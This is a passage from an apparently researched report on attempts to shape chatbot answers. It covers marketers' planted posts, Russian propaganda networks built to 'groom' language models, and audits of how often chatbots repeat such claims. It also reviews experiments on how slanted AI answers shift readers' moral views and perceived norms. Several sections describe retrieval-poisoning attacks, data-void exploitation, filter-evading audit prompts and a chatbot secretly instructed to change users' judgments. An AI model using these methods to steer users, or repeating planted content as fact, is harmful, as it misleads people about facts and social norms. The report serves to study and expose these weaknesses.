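The moderators moved the subject into weekly megathreads, single long discussions that they can watch more easily, rather than banning it. This may also make the posts less useful to marketers, because a thread with a general title matches a specific question less closely. However, assistants can still read the older threads, and honest members can no longer start their own discussions of the subject.

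Reddit told 404 Media that it removes manipulative content through human review and automated tools, and that it gives moderators software that detects likely spammers. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* describes systems that use language models to look for coordinated fake behaviour from the moment someone creates an account. Reddit says its automated systems catch about 25,000 posts and comments a day, and that users saw 20% less spam from January to March 2026 than in the three months before. That period ended before the biohackers' announcement, so the 20% figure does not show whether the new systems stop campaigns like theirs. It also leaves out any planted posts that Reddit failed to recognise.

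Companies still have commercial reasons to run such campaigns. PPC Land reports that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its data, that OpenAI also has a licence, and that customers of the marketing company HubSpot lost 27% of their visits from ordinary search in a year. One firm, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts". The advertisement is evidence that clients can buy such a service, but not that it works, and the reports don't connect RedRover to the peptide posts. The vendor that planted an invented medical technique for $14, however, was shown to have reached one assistant.

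### A pastime that nobody had

Germain's hot-dog article contained an invented champion and an invented norm, the claim that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists. Germain says the assistants repeated the article's information, but doesn't say whether they repeated the claim about popularity.

Another of his inventions, a list of the best traffic police at hula-hooping, comes closer. It named made-up officers and the departments they supposedly worked for. During the interview, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched Google for the subject. According to the AI summary, several police officers had gained attention for combining hula-hooping with their work. It then described two of the invented officers. The summary had turned a list of individuals into a statement about what some police officers do.

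That is probably the plainest published example of an assistant presenting a made-up practice as real. The test was also about as easy as it could be, because no other page covered the subject, the search used the same terms as the article, and the question was worded as if hula-hooping traffic police exist. There was no claim in the summary that the practice was widespread or popular. Germain found the same weakness in more serious cases, including information about a medical product that came from a fake study on a company's website.

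### Policy positions and moral causes

Groups with no product to sell can use the same methods. An industry group that opposes a recording law could publish the same kinds of guides, lists and statistics to make its position look mainstream, or it could hire a public affairs firm, a company that works to influence policy debates, to do this. Clients cannot see inside the assistants, so a firm's promise to place a position in chatbot answers is no more informative than RedRover's advertisement.

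Some supporters of evidence-based charity also urge organisations to optimise their pages so that assistants will pick up ideas such as moral circle expansion, the effort to extend moral concern to more beings, including animals. Their advice is mostly unremarkable: writing headings as questions, putting a short answer under each, using plain language, keeping entries in public databases accurate, and getting credible organisations to link to the page. They also recommend logging how different assistants answer important questions.

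Whether a campaign page affects what an assistant presents as normal depends on what the page claims. A charity may argue that people ought to care about farmed fish. If an assistant repeats that argument and attributes it to the charity, the user sees a moral view and can judge it. But if the charity writes that most people now care about farmed fish, it is making a claim about other people, and its good intentions are not evidence for that claim. An assistant can also turn a moral argument into a claim about what people believe, for example by shortening "advocates argue that fish deserve moral concern" to "there is growing concern for fish".

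There is little evidence that such work changes answers about policies or values. Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding statistics to a page worked particularly well for questions of law, government and opinion, and adding quotations for questions about people and society, but they measured how much of the answer drew on the page, not which side it took. Puerto and colleagues found no gain on debate questions. The Fudan team's planted opinion articles rarely made it into an answer. One-sided documents have so far shifted conclusions only in laboratory systems.

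None of these tests compares a commercial assistant's answers about social norms before and after a GEO campaign. The comparison would not be difficult. Researchers could choose 20 obscure practices, ask several assistants about each one in different wordings, publish pages about ten of them chosen at random, and keep asking about all 20. The other ten would show how much the answers change without new pages. Martinez recommends such controls and suggests starting with seven or eight repetitions of each question, because the sources change so much from run to run.

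Companies that track brands for clients collect repeated answers on a large scale, but mostly without untouched topics to compare them with. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* covers 100,000 answers, but it ends by proposing tests of whether its recommendations cause any improvement. A researcher who ran the experiment on norms would also face an ethical problem that brand trackers don't have, because a successful experiment would mislead real users about what other people accept. Using invented practices would reduce the harm, but the Fudan results suggest that it would also make planting content look easier than it is.

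## Have state propaganda networks changed what chatbots say?

Governments also publish material that seems to be meant for AI assistants. Since March 2025, at least six research groups have asked chatbots about subjects of state propaganda, mostly Russian, and counted how often the answers repeated it or cited its publishers. Their main figures range from 5% to 71%. The chatbots repeated some false claims and linked to some propaganda sites, most often when asked about obscure or invented details. But the audits have no record of what the same chatbots said before the propaganda appeared, so they cannot show how much it changed the answers.

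### A network that copies instead of writing

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites named after the Russian word for truth. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites that produce no original articles and republish pro-Russian material on a massive scale. The sites first covered local news in Russia and Ukraine. The day after Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, they turned to the occupied parts of Ukraine, and later to Western countries that supported Ukraine. VIGINUM also named TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea, as the network's administrator (Danshyna, *Don’t ask ChatGPT*).

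Within weeks of the network's exposure, European fact-checkers found that it had expanded significantly, according to EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024). By the following spring, it had at least 150 domains in 46 languages and targeted 49 countries, The Daily Declaration (2025) reported. (One domain can host several sites, so this doesn't mean the network had shrunk.) The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 10,000 articles a day, but thought the true figure was probably higher because its sample left out some of the most active sites.

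The sites seem to have very few human readers, so their output is hard to explain as ordinary propaganda. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites are written for machines. It called the practice LLM grooming, which means publishing in bulk to make language models repeat a chosen narrative. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reached the same conclusion. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes its view that the network publishes false claims to affect AI models' responses rather than "targeting human readers".

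The inference is plausible, but search spammers also copy thousands of articles. VIGINUM (2024) explained the network's automation and search engine optimization as ways to reach a wide audience. The sites also shifted to covering the war nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is very unlikely that their operators built them to influence chatbots, although they may have started using them for that since.

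### Training data or search results?

Mass-published articles could reach a chatbot through the text that developers train it on or the pages it retrieves. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, looked for evidence of the training route in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

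That is rapid growth from almost nothing. Each monthly crawl covers about 2 billion items, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one. They could still affect what chatbots say about subjects that few other pages cover.

DFRLab tested whether such pages end up in a model by giving a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, almost word for word. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Developers filter and deduplicate what they take from the archive, so a page's presence there does not mean a model learned it.

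The experiment could not test the Pravda network's effect, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. It also measured only whether the model had memorized text. A model that can recite an RT article when given the first sentence may still tell a user that the article's claims are false.

DFRLab considers training data the more serious problem, because a developer can block a website from a chatbot's searches but would have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned. It cites the 250-document study to show how little material is needed, but the documents in that study implanted a hidden trigger, which is a different task from changing what a model tells everyone about Ukraine.

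### Six audits

Auditing a chatbot's answers can reveal propaganda that arrived by either route. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) carried out the first widely reported audit for NewsGuard, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*. They asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread.

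Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern thought the resulting figure was misleading and ran their own test. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question in two cities, using four separate instances of each chatbot per city, for a total of 416 responses.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, looked only at the sources chatbots cited. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports how often ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cited Russian state media, or sites that researchers have tied to the Russian state, when answering 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used a much wider definition of propaganda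 and asked about Gaza and Taiwan as well as Ukraine (Siskind, 2026, *AI-Amplified Narratives*).

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, an audit by Miller, Perry and Devine of a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and turned them into prompts in English, French and German for models from five companies.

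The newest audit, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), covers two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. It focuses on topics that mainstream news outlets had barely covered.

| Audit | Responses | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
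| | | Linked to the Pravda network | 12% |
| Manchester and Bern, October 2025 | 416 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| | | Linked to the Pravda network | 8% |
| | | Used such a link to support a false claim | 1% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | 300 | Cited a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies, March 2026 | About 180 questions | Cited state-aligned media from any of several countries | 57% |
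| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Endorsed the propaganda or treated it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
| | | Discussed the claims without revealing the source's status | 30.9% |
| | | Rejected or debunked the claims | 52% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 128 per model | Repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites | 70% and 71% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the difference comes from how propaganda is defined. The 57% figure depends heavily on counting Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, which appeared for 52% of the questions. Siskind gives reasons for including it, such as its funding and Qatar's lack of press freedom, but a reader who thinks of propaganda as Russian fake news sites would be misled by the total. For neutral questions about Ukraine, Kremlin-aligned outlets such as Pravda and the news agency TASS appeared in 20% of cases.

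A chatbot may also cite state media without misleading anyone, for example by linking to TASS for a Russian government statement. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted such links regardless of how the chatbot used them, so its 18% isn't comparable to NewsGuard's 33%.

Researchers who assessed the answers used different criteria. Alyukov and colleagues counted a response only if it confirmed a false claim. Ten other responses rejected the claim but linked to the Pravda network as one side of "conflicting reports". Demos would probably have counted at least some of these, because its 16.6% includes answers that treated the propaganda as a legitimate part of the debate. Adding all ten would raise Alyukov and colleagues' count from 21 responses to 31, or about 7.5%. That is still less than half of the Demos figure, so other differences between the audits must also contribute to the gap.

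Demos's researchers put answers in the 30.9% group for leaving out that the source was under sanctions, and these answers did not necessarily accept the claim. Adding the 30.9% to the 16.6% therefore doesn't show that nearly half of the answers spread propaganda.

NewsGuard's figure has attracted the most criticism. Alyukov and colleagues object that the company did not publish its full list of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, that its prompts were obscure and designed to get around safety filters, and that it confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. The last objection may be only partly right, because according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, NewsGuard put 48% of responses in a separate category for debunking and 18% in another for giving no answer. An outright rebuttal should not have counted as repetition. But without the classification rules,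 outsiders can't tell how NewsGuard treated an answer that repeated a claim and called it disputed.

Testing chatbots on obscure claims is a legitimate way to look for a weakness, as long as nobody presents the result as a rate for ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues included five of NewsGuard's claims among their 13 questions. Even if all 21 of their false answers had come from these five, the rate for those five would have been 21 out of 160, or 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. The choice of claims can't explain the whole gap unless NewsGuard's other ten claims drew false answers much more often. The rest of the gap is probably due to how the two groups phrased their prompts, how they classified the answers, and which chatbots they tested.

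The clearest evidence that phrasing matters comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which asked chatbots about each topic in three ways. Responses linked to Russian state sources 11% of the time when the question was neutral, 18% when it assumed a pro-Russian view, such as why NATO started the war, and 24% when the user claimed to be a journalist and asked for evidence of a pro-Russian story. Some of these requests were bound to return Russian sources, since few others make the claims.

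Results also differed widely between chatbots, which the averages don't show. In the Manchester and Bern audit, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 responses that linked to the Pravda network, and Grok produced the other six. Copilot linked to the network in 27% of its responses, including all eight times it was asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to the network.

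Even versions of the same chatbot can differ. In a small additional test in Britain, the newer Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its responses, while Grok-2 supported none. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these audits, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what chatbots do now.

### OpenAI's objection to the Demos audit

When Demos tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, the model cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice to support a claim that Ukraine was sending processed human flesh to military warehouses and shops. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model and had offered it only through its API, the interface developers use to build their own products. Nilsson-Julien reports that Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model Demos tested from its ready-made assistant.

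The 16.6% figure may not be the rate at which ChatGPT spreads propaganda, because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model and a public chatbot adds its own instructions, search system and filters. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' public websites because they wanted to see what ordinary users see. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content.

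The objection is limited because developers put API models into products the public uses, often without the safeguards OpenAI adds to ChatGPT. It also doesn't cover the other four companies' models. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral gave a figure for its public chatbot, which would have been the most useful reply.

### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots link to the network because of data voids, topics on which reliable pages are scarce, and not because grooming has succeeded. They reason that successful grooming would lead chatbots to cite the network in response to many kinds of questions, while data voids would produce links mainly for obscure ones. Their results fit the second prediction, as these counts from their appendix show.

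| Type of question | Example | Responses | Linked to the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that news outlets have debunked | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's claims | Whether fighters of a Ukrainian battalion burned an effigy of Donald Trump | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in the network's stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

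The zero is reassuring, but it rests on only three questions, each asked 32 times. Siskind gives a counterexample in which Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures in the Ukraine war, a subject that news outlets cover constantly. The first 100 results of an ordinary Google search for the same question included no Pravda pages.

However, the test can't separate grooming from a data void, because both explanations predict that the links will cluster around obscure questions. A publisher that intends to influence chatbots should succeed first where the web has little competing content. The Fudan team, for example, planted its posts deliberately, and they did far better on an invented concept than on a debated one.

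Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that the Pravda network does. It translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and they would expect a network looking for gaps to concentrate on niche topics. That test seems too demanding, because a publisher that copies everything will fill many gaps without looking for them.

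A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing a story. No newspaper will have written about 13 secret laboratories in Armenia before someone makes them up, so at first the only pages about them are false. GDI likewise describes data voids as blind spots that adversaries can create as well as exploit. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in the American midterm elections, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video, which researchers have linked to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

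Some voids exist only for chatbots. Siskind cites a study by a public relations firm in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media are usually free to read and open to crawlers. A chatbot may therefore find mainly propaganda on a subject that reliable newspapers have covered well, which could explain an answer like Claude's on casualties.

The stronger part of the argument against grooming is that the Pravda network itself seems to contribute little. Only four responses in the Manchester and Bern audit used one of its links to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers did not visibly rely on it. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network. Its errors may have come from other websites, its training data or guessing. Maristany de las Casas likewise found only two links to the network in 300 responses, although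 18% cited some source tied to the Russian state.

Because the network copies its articles, a chatbot that cites it might have found the same claim elsewhere without it. The network's contribution could be translating the articles or publishing them at new addresses that blocklists don't yet include. A chatbot company could measure the network's effect by removing its pages from the company's own search index and asking the same questions again. A large change in the answers would show that mass publication had worked, regardless of why the topic was vulnerable.

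### Project 2026

In June 2026, much clearer evidence of intent emerged about a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the company, including a plan called Project 2026 to build reference sites that look like Wikipedia, along with media outlets and fake think tanks, to shape how people and chatbots understand politics.

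One proposal was for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia, where editors would see which pages attracted the most readers and insert narratives favourable to Russia. A document about Germany stated that the agency had created 200,000 web pages. The document also set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. An outside company can't train ChatGPT in the usual sense, so "train" probably meant getting the articles into the platforms' search results or future training data.

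Most of the files carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers who saw them thought they were genuine. The journalists also used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed. Baker and Bengani note that such evidence is hard to fake.

The files show what the agency planned and what it told its clients, neither of which is evidence that any chatbot changed its answers. The agency had commercial reasons to exaggerate. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets. A target of six trained platforms a month looks like a figure meant for a contractor's progress report.

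The known results in Armenia are modest. The journalists found three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia. The sites' web host suspended them on 9 June, two days after the main target of Russian false stories won an election. A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation doubted that such copies could last, because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. A short life matters less for influencing a chatbot than for keeping regular readers, because a page only has to be online when the chatbot searches.

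The imitation think tanks may be the more promising method. One rewrites articles from established journals to emphasise Kremlin talking points. Its summary of a paper on European energy concluded that Europe faces a political and economic crisis, a conclusion the original paper did not draw. An assistant that retrieved only the summary could attribute this conclusion to a respectable institute. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI disrupted a suspected Russian social media campaign that also included a "think tank".

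The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, an opinion article, uses the leak to argue that the Manchester and Bern findings are less reassuring than they seem. The audit took place 14 months before the documents became public, and if errors are concentrated in data voids, a campaign to fill those voids should produce more errors. This is a fair warning about the future, but it doesn't make the 5% figure wrong for April 2025.

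The Demos audit suggests how connected sites can help a propaganda operation. Miller (2026) explains in *AI Manipulation* that the chatbots cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links, which made one source look like many. An assistant that treated each link as separate confirmation would overestimate the support for the material's claims. Miller also reports that 98% of the operation's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This alone is weak evidence that the operators were targeting chatbots, because many ordinary websites do the same.

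### Almost all the tested claims were factual

All 13 questions in the Manchester and Bern audit were about matters of fact, such as whether a Ukrainian official stole $46 million or a Russian missile killed NATO generals. The Demos claims were also about matters of fact, and were so lurid that a mainstream news outlet would be unlikely to repeat them. A chatbot can reject such a claim by finding a denial or noticing that no reliable outlet reports it, but a false claim about what people consider acceptable may never have been denied.

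A few questions came closer to norms. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked chatbots whether Ukrainian refugees were upsetting their host countries, which is partly a question about public attitudes. Of its five topics, refugees produced the fewest responses with Russian state sources, possibly because many reliable organisations write about refugees, though the institute did not test this. Siskind asked about the international community's position on Taiwan, which concerns what other countries accept, but reports no separate result for that question.

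The closest example of a state campaign about opinion is Israeli. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, August 2026) described the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which Israel pays for and an American advertising firm runs. The institute had published more than 100 articles in less than a month, each with a question as its headline. An AI detector classified the three articles Gault tested as entirely AI-written, and the site includes a file meant to help language models read it. The firm also advertises a service for shaping how AI models explain a client's story.

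One of the institute's articles is about why people see Israel as the aggressor. In another, on whether there is a policy of starvation in Gaza, the institute concedes that readers may have seen the accusation presented as a consensus, but argues that several organisations making the same assertion do not amount to a legal finding. This may be a reasonable point about evidence, since repeated assertions can share a single basis. It also gives an assistant a reason to describe a widely held view as less settled. The institute discloses its funding at the foot of every page, but an assistant could repeat the argument without the disclosure. Gault reports no test of whether chatbots' answers changed.

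If norms follow the same pattern as facts, state propaganda should have little effect on answers about whether most Europeans support helping Ukraine, because pollsters ask about that regularly. It should have more effect on answers about whether people in a particular town still welcome refugees, because perhaps nobody has asked them. Newspapers that block AI systems could also widen such gaps in information about workplace manners. An AI system may be unable to read a newspaper's etiquette column about AI notetakers, but it can read the guides that notetaker companies publish.

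## Do skewed answers change what people think is acceptable?

An answer that calls silent recording normal matters only if the reader believes it or acts on it. In four experiments, slanted AI answers shifted readers' opinions on contested issues by between 8% and about a third of the rating scale. None of the experiments measured what readers thought other people accept, which is the belief that an answer about a norm is most likely to change. The evidence on that belief comes mainly from older psychology research, plus one small study of AI agents.

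### What people thought after reading slanted answers

Gong and colleagues tested whether Topic-FlipRAG, the attack that shifted a laboratory system's answers across a whole topic, also changed readers' views. They split 54 college students into two groups of 27 without telling them the purpose of the study. One group used an ordinary question-answering service, and the other used a version with planted documents. The students went through three rounds of questions on each of two topics, then rated their own views on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour).

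The planted documents argued that people should become vegetarian, and the group that used the skewed service averaged 0.61 on that question, compared with 0.45 for the other group. The documents on space argued that humans should not colonise it, and the group that used the skewed service averaged 0.59, compared with 0.76 for the other group. The paper describes these results as shifts of more than 16%. The percentage refers to the length of the scale, where 16% is about one step out of seven, and not to the share of students who changed sides.

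The students gave their opinions only afterwards, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Gong and colleagues also report no significance test for the averages. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about a quarter of the scale, the 95% confidence interval for the vegetarian result would run from roughly 0.03 to 0.29. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

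*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, reports a similar comparison on three other topics. All three differences were statistically significant, and the largest was on medical aid in dying, the topic closest to a moral norm.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a much larger and better-controlled test. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about the topic's benefits, four about its harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

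| Experiment | Topic | Side the answers favoured | Difference in average opinion, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Becoming vegetarian | For | 16% |
| | Colonising space | Against | 17% |
| *FlippedRAG* | Genetically modified organisms | For | 11% |
| | Corporate income tax | Against | 15% |
| | Medical aid in dying | Against | 34% |
| Xu and colleagues | Four health topics | For | 8% |
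| | | Against | 8% |

Everything in the summaries also appeared in the results below them, so the shift came entirely from selection and emphasis. An assistant that reads a survey and a vendor's blog post, then reports only the blog post, would be selecting information in much the same way. The effect was smaller than in the student experiments, perhaps because participants saw only one short summary and the opposing results were still on the page.

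Summaries about harms also made people less willing to consume the product or support it in policy. Summaries about benefits had no significant effect on either, but the difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant. The benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the issue, as is the case for someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar workplace custom. However, participants only looked at a static page and answered questions straight away, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

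### Would readers notice?

In their later work on DiscourseFlip, Gong and colleagues measured opinions before and after the questions. They recruited 81 students and used Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James as topics. Opinions stayed largely stable among students who used the ordinary system, but 52% of those who used the manipulated one moved towards the planted side, with average shifts of 23% and 24% of the scale. If those averages cover only the students who moved, the whole group shifted by about 12%.

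The researchers asked another group to look for signs of manipulation in the same answers. Only 22% correctly identified Biden as the target, but another 52% suspected manipulation aimed at something else, so only a quarter thought the answers about him were normal. For James, the figures were 7% and 41%. The attack was therefore easier to notice than the researchers suggest, though ordinary users aren't told to look for bias.

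### Five minutes with a chatbot that argues about morals

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people at the University of Hong Kong read short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each one was on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again.

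In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the person's mind. It argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5 (at exactly 5, it chose a side at random). In the other four rounds, a chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios again.

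| Chatbot's aim | People in the analysis | Before | Just after | Two weeks later | Cohen's *d*, just after | Cohen's *d*, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| More lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | no significant change | no significant change |

Cohen's *d* expresses a change in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The paper's abstract gives the largest value as 2.07 instead of 2.27. The values are so high partly because participants' average ratings were close together to begin with. On the rating scale, the chatbot made people about half a point more lenient or one and a quarter points stricter.

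Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant. Some of the change might also have happened without the chatbot, because it always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them. The researchers checked for this by looking at scenarios from the neutral rounds that had started above 5. Those ratings didn't fall in the first session, which supports an immediate effect. They did fall over the next two weeks, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. This narrowed the gap between them, so the lasting effect on leniency is probably smaller than the table suggests.

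The chatbots had only a weak and inconsistent influence on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

This chatbot had each person's opinion, instructions to change it, and five minutes to answer objections, and it was not reading planted pages. An assistant that repeats a notetaker company's claim has no instructions to change the user's opinion, and the user may read one paragraph and leave. The study is better evidence that moral judgments can change at all than of how much a skewed search answer would change them.

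### Beliefs about other people

A perceived norm is a person's belief about what other people find acceptable, and it can change without the person's own opinion changing. For example, an office worker can still dislike silent recording but come to believe that everyone else is fine with it.

*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017) followed 1,063 people through five surveys and found that perceived public support for same-sex marriage rose after the US Supreme Court ruled for it in 2015. Personal opinions typically stayed the same, the researchers write in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*. They also ran an experiment before the ruling. People who read that the court would probably rule in favour gave higher estimates of public support than people who read the opposite, according to Princeton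 SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). Personal attitudes also changed in the experiment, unlike in the surveys.

A chatbot has less authority than a supreme court. Tankard and Paluck (2016), in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, argue that influence over perceived norms depends on the source of the information and on people's relationship to that source. Nobody seems to have measured how assistants compare with other sources in this respect. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that trust matters, since several of the effects were stronger among people who trusted AI more.

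People can also be collectively wrong about a norm, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. College students have tended to believe that they are less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student is, which can't be true of most of them. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly thought was the norm, while the women's did not. The same mistake could easily arise in a meeting with an AI notetaker if several people mind but say nothing, and each takes the others' silence for acceptance. An assistant that calls silent recording standard practice would reinforce their mistaken belief that the others don't mind.

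Just hearing that a norm is changing can affect behaviour. Stanford News' *Changing behaviors may be easier when people see norms changing* describes a test by the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Greg Walton at a campus café. Among people in the queue who read that others "limit how much meat they eat", 17% ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 34% of those who read that others "are starting to limit" it.

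In another of their tests, signs in student laundry rooms said either that most residents used full loads or that residents were changing and most now did. The number of loads fell by 10% with the first sign and by nearly 30% with the second, and it didn't change in buildings without signs. The messages that worked best described a change in behavior, as would a planted claim that people have stopped asking before they record. But those messages were about local people the readers might know, so an assistant's remark about "most workplaces" may have less effect.

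Some attempts to shift perceived norms fail. The Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage* describes a film whose characters reported corruption. Researchers had predicted that viewers would come to think reporting was common in their own community. The viewers didn't think reporting was increasing, even in places where it was.

One explanation may be that people check such claims against what they see. In *Social change via social norms*, Prentice and Paluck describe norms as hypotheses that people repeatedly test against observations. If a user records a meeting on an assistant's advice and a colleague objects, the objection is evidence that recording isn't accepted there. But if colleagues disapprove and stay silent, their silence will wrongly suggest that it is.

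Only one of the AI experiments measured perceived norms. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) had 29 people talk with five AI agents that argued for donating to Save the Children. For some participants, the agents' profiles matched their own age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. These participants perceived stronger norms in favour of donating than those whose agents had different profiles. Their average offer from a $5 payment rose from $0.23 to $1.04, compared with $0.16 to $0.38 in the other group.

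The study was a pilot with no control group without agents, so it can't show how much the agents changed perceived norms overall. Some of its questions also concerned pressure from the agents rather than beliefs about what people do. Still, one participant wrote of the chatbots that "if others are doing it, I should do the same".

### Can a false claim produce its own evidence?

If answers change behaviour, they may also change what later searches find. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people ask an assistant whether they need to announce a notetaker, and a vendor's pages have skewed the answer for half of them. If 10% of those 5,000 people stop announcing it, and one in 100 of those 500 mentions this in a public post, that adds five pages to the web. If the question had ten pages before, the new ones would make up a third of the total.

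The five posts would be honest accounts by people with nothing to sell, so no filter for planted content should remove them. They would be real evidence that some people record without asking, but they would not be independent of one another, because one company's claim lay behind them all. Deleting the company's original article wouldn't remove the posts.

The loop could also correct itself. More silent recording would probably lead to more complaints, and an assistant can retrieve an angry column about notetakers as easily as a vendor's guide. Which kind of page becomes more common faster depends on whether people who object to the recording say so publicly.

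Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a mathematical account of a related loop, in which a model learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from the model. Both sides treat the other's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own. In their model of one AI and *N* − 1 people, the group becomes confident in a false belief when

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

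Here *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means as much weight as they give their own belief. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 meet the condition, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people and systems may give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The equations also assume a fixed truth that beliefs don't affect, which doesn't hold for a norm.

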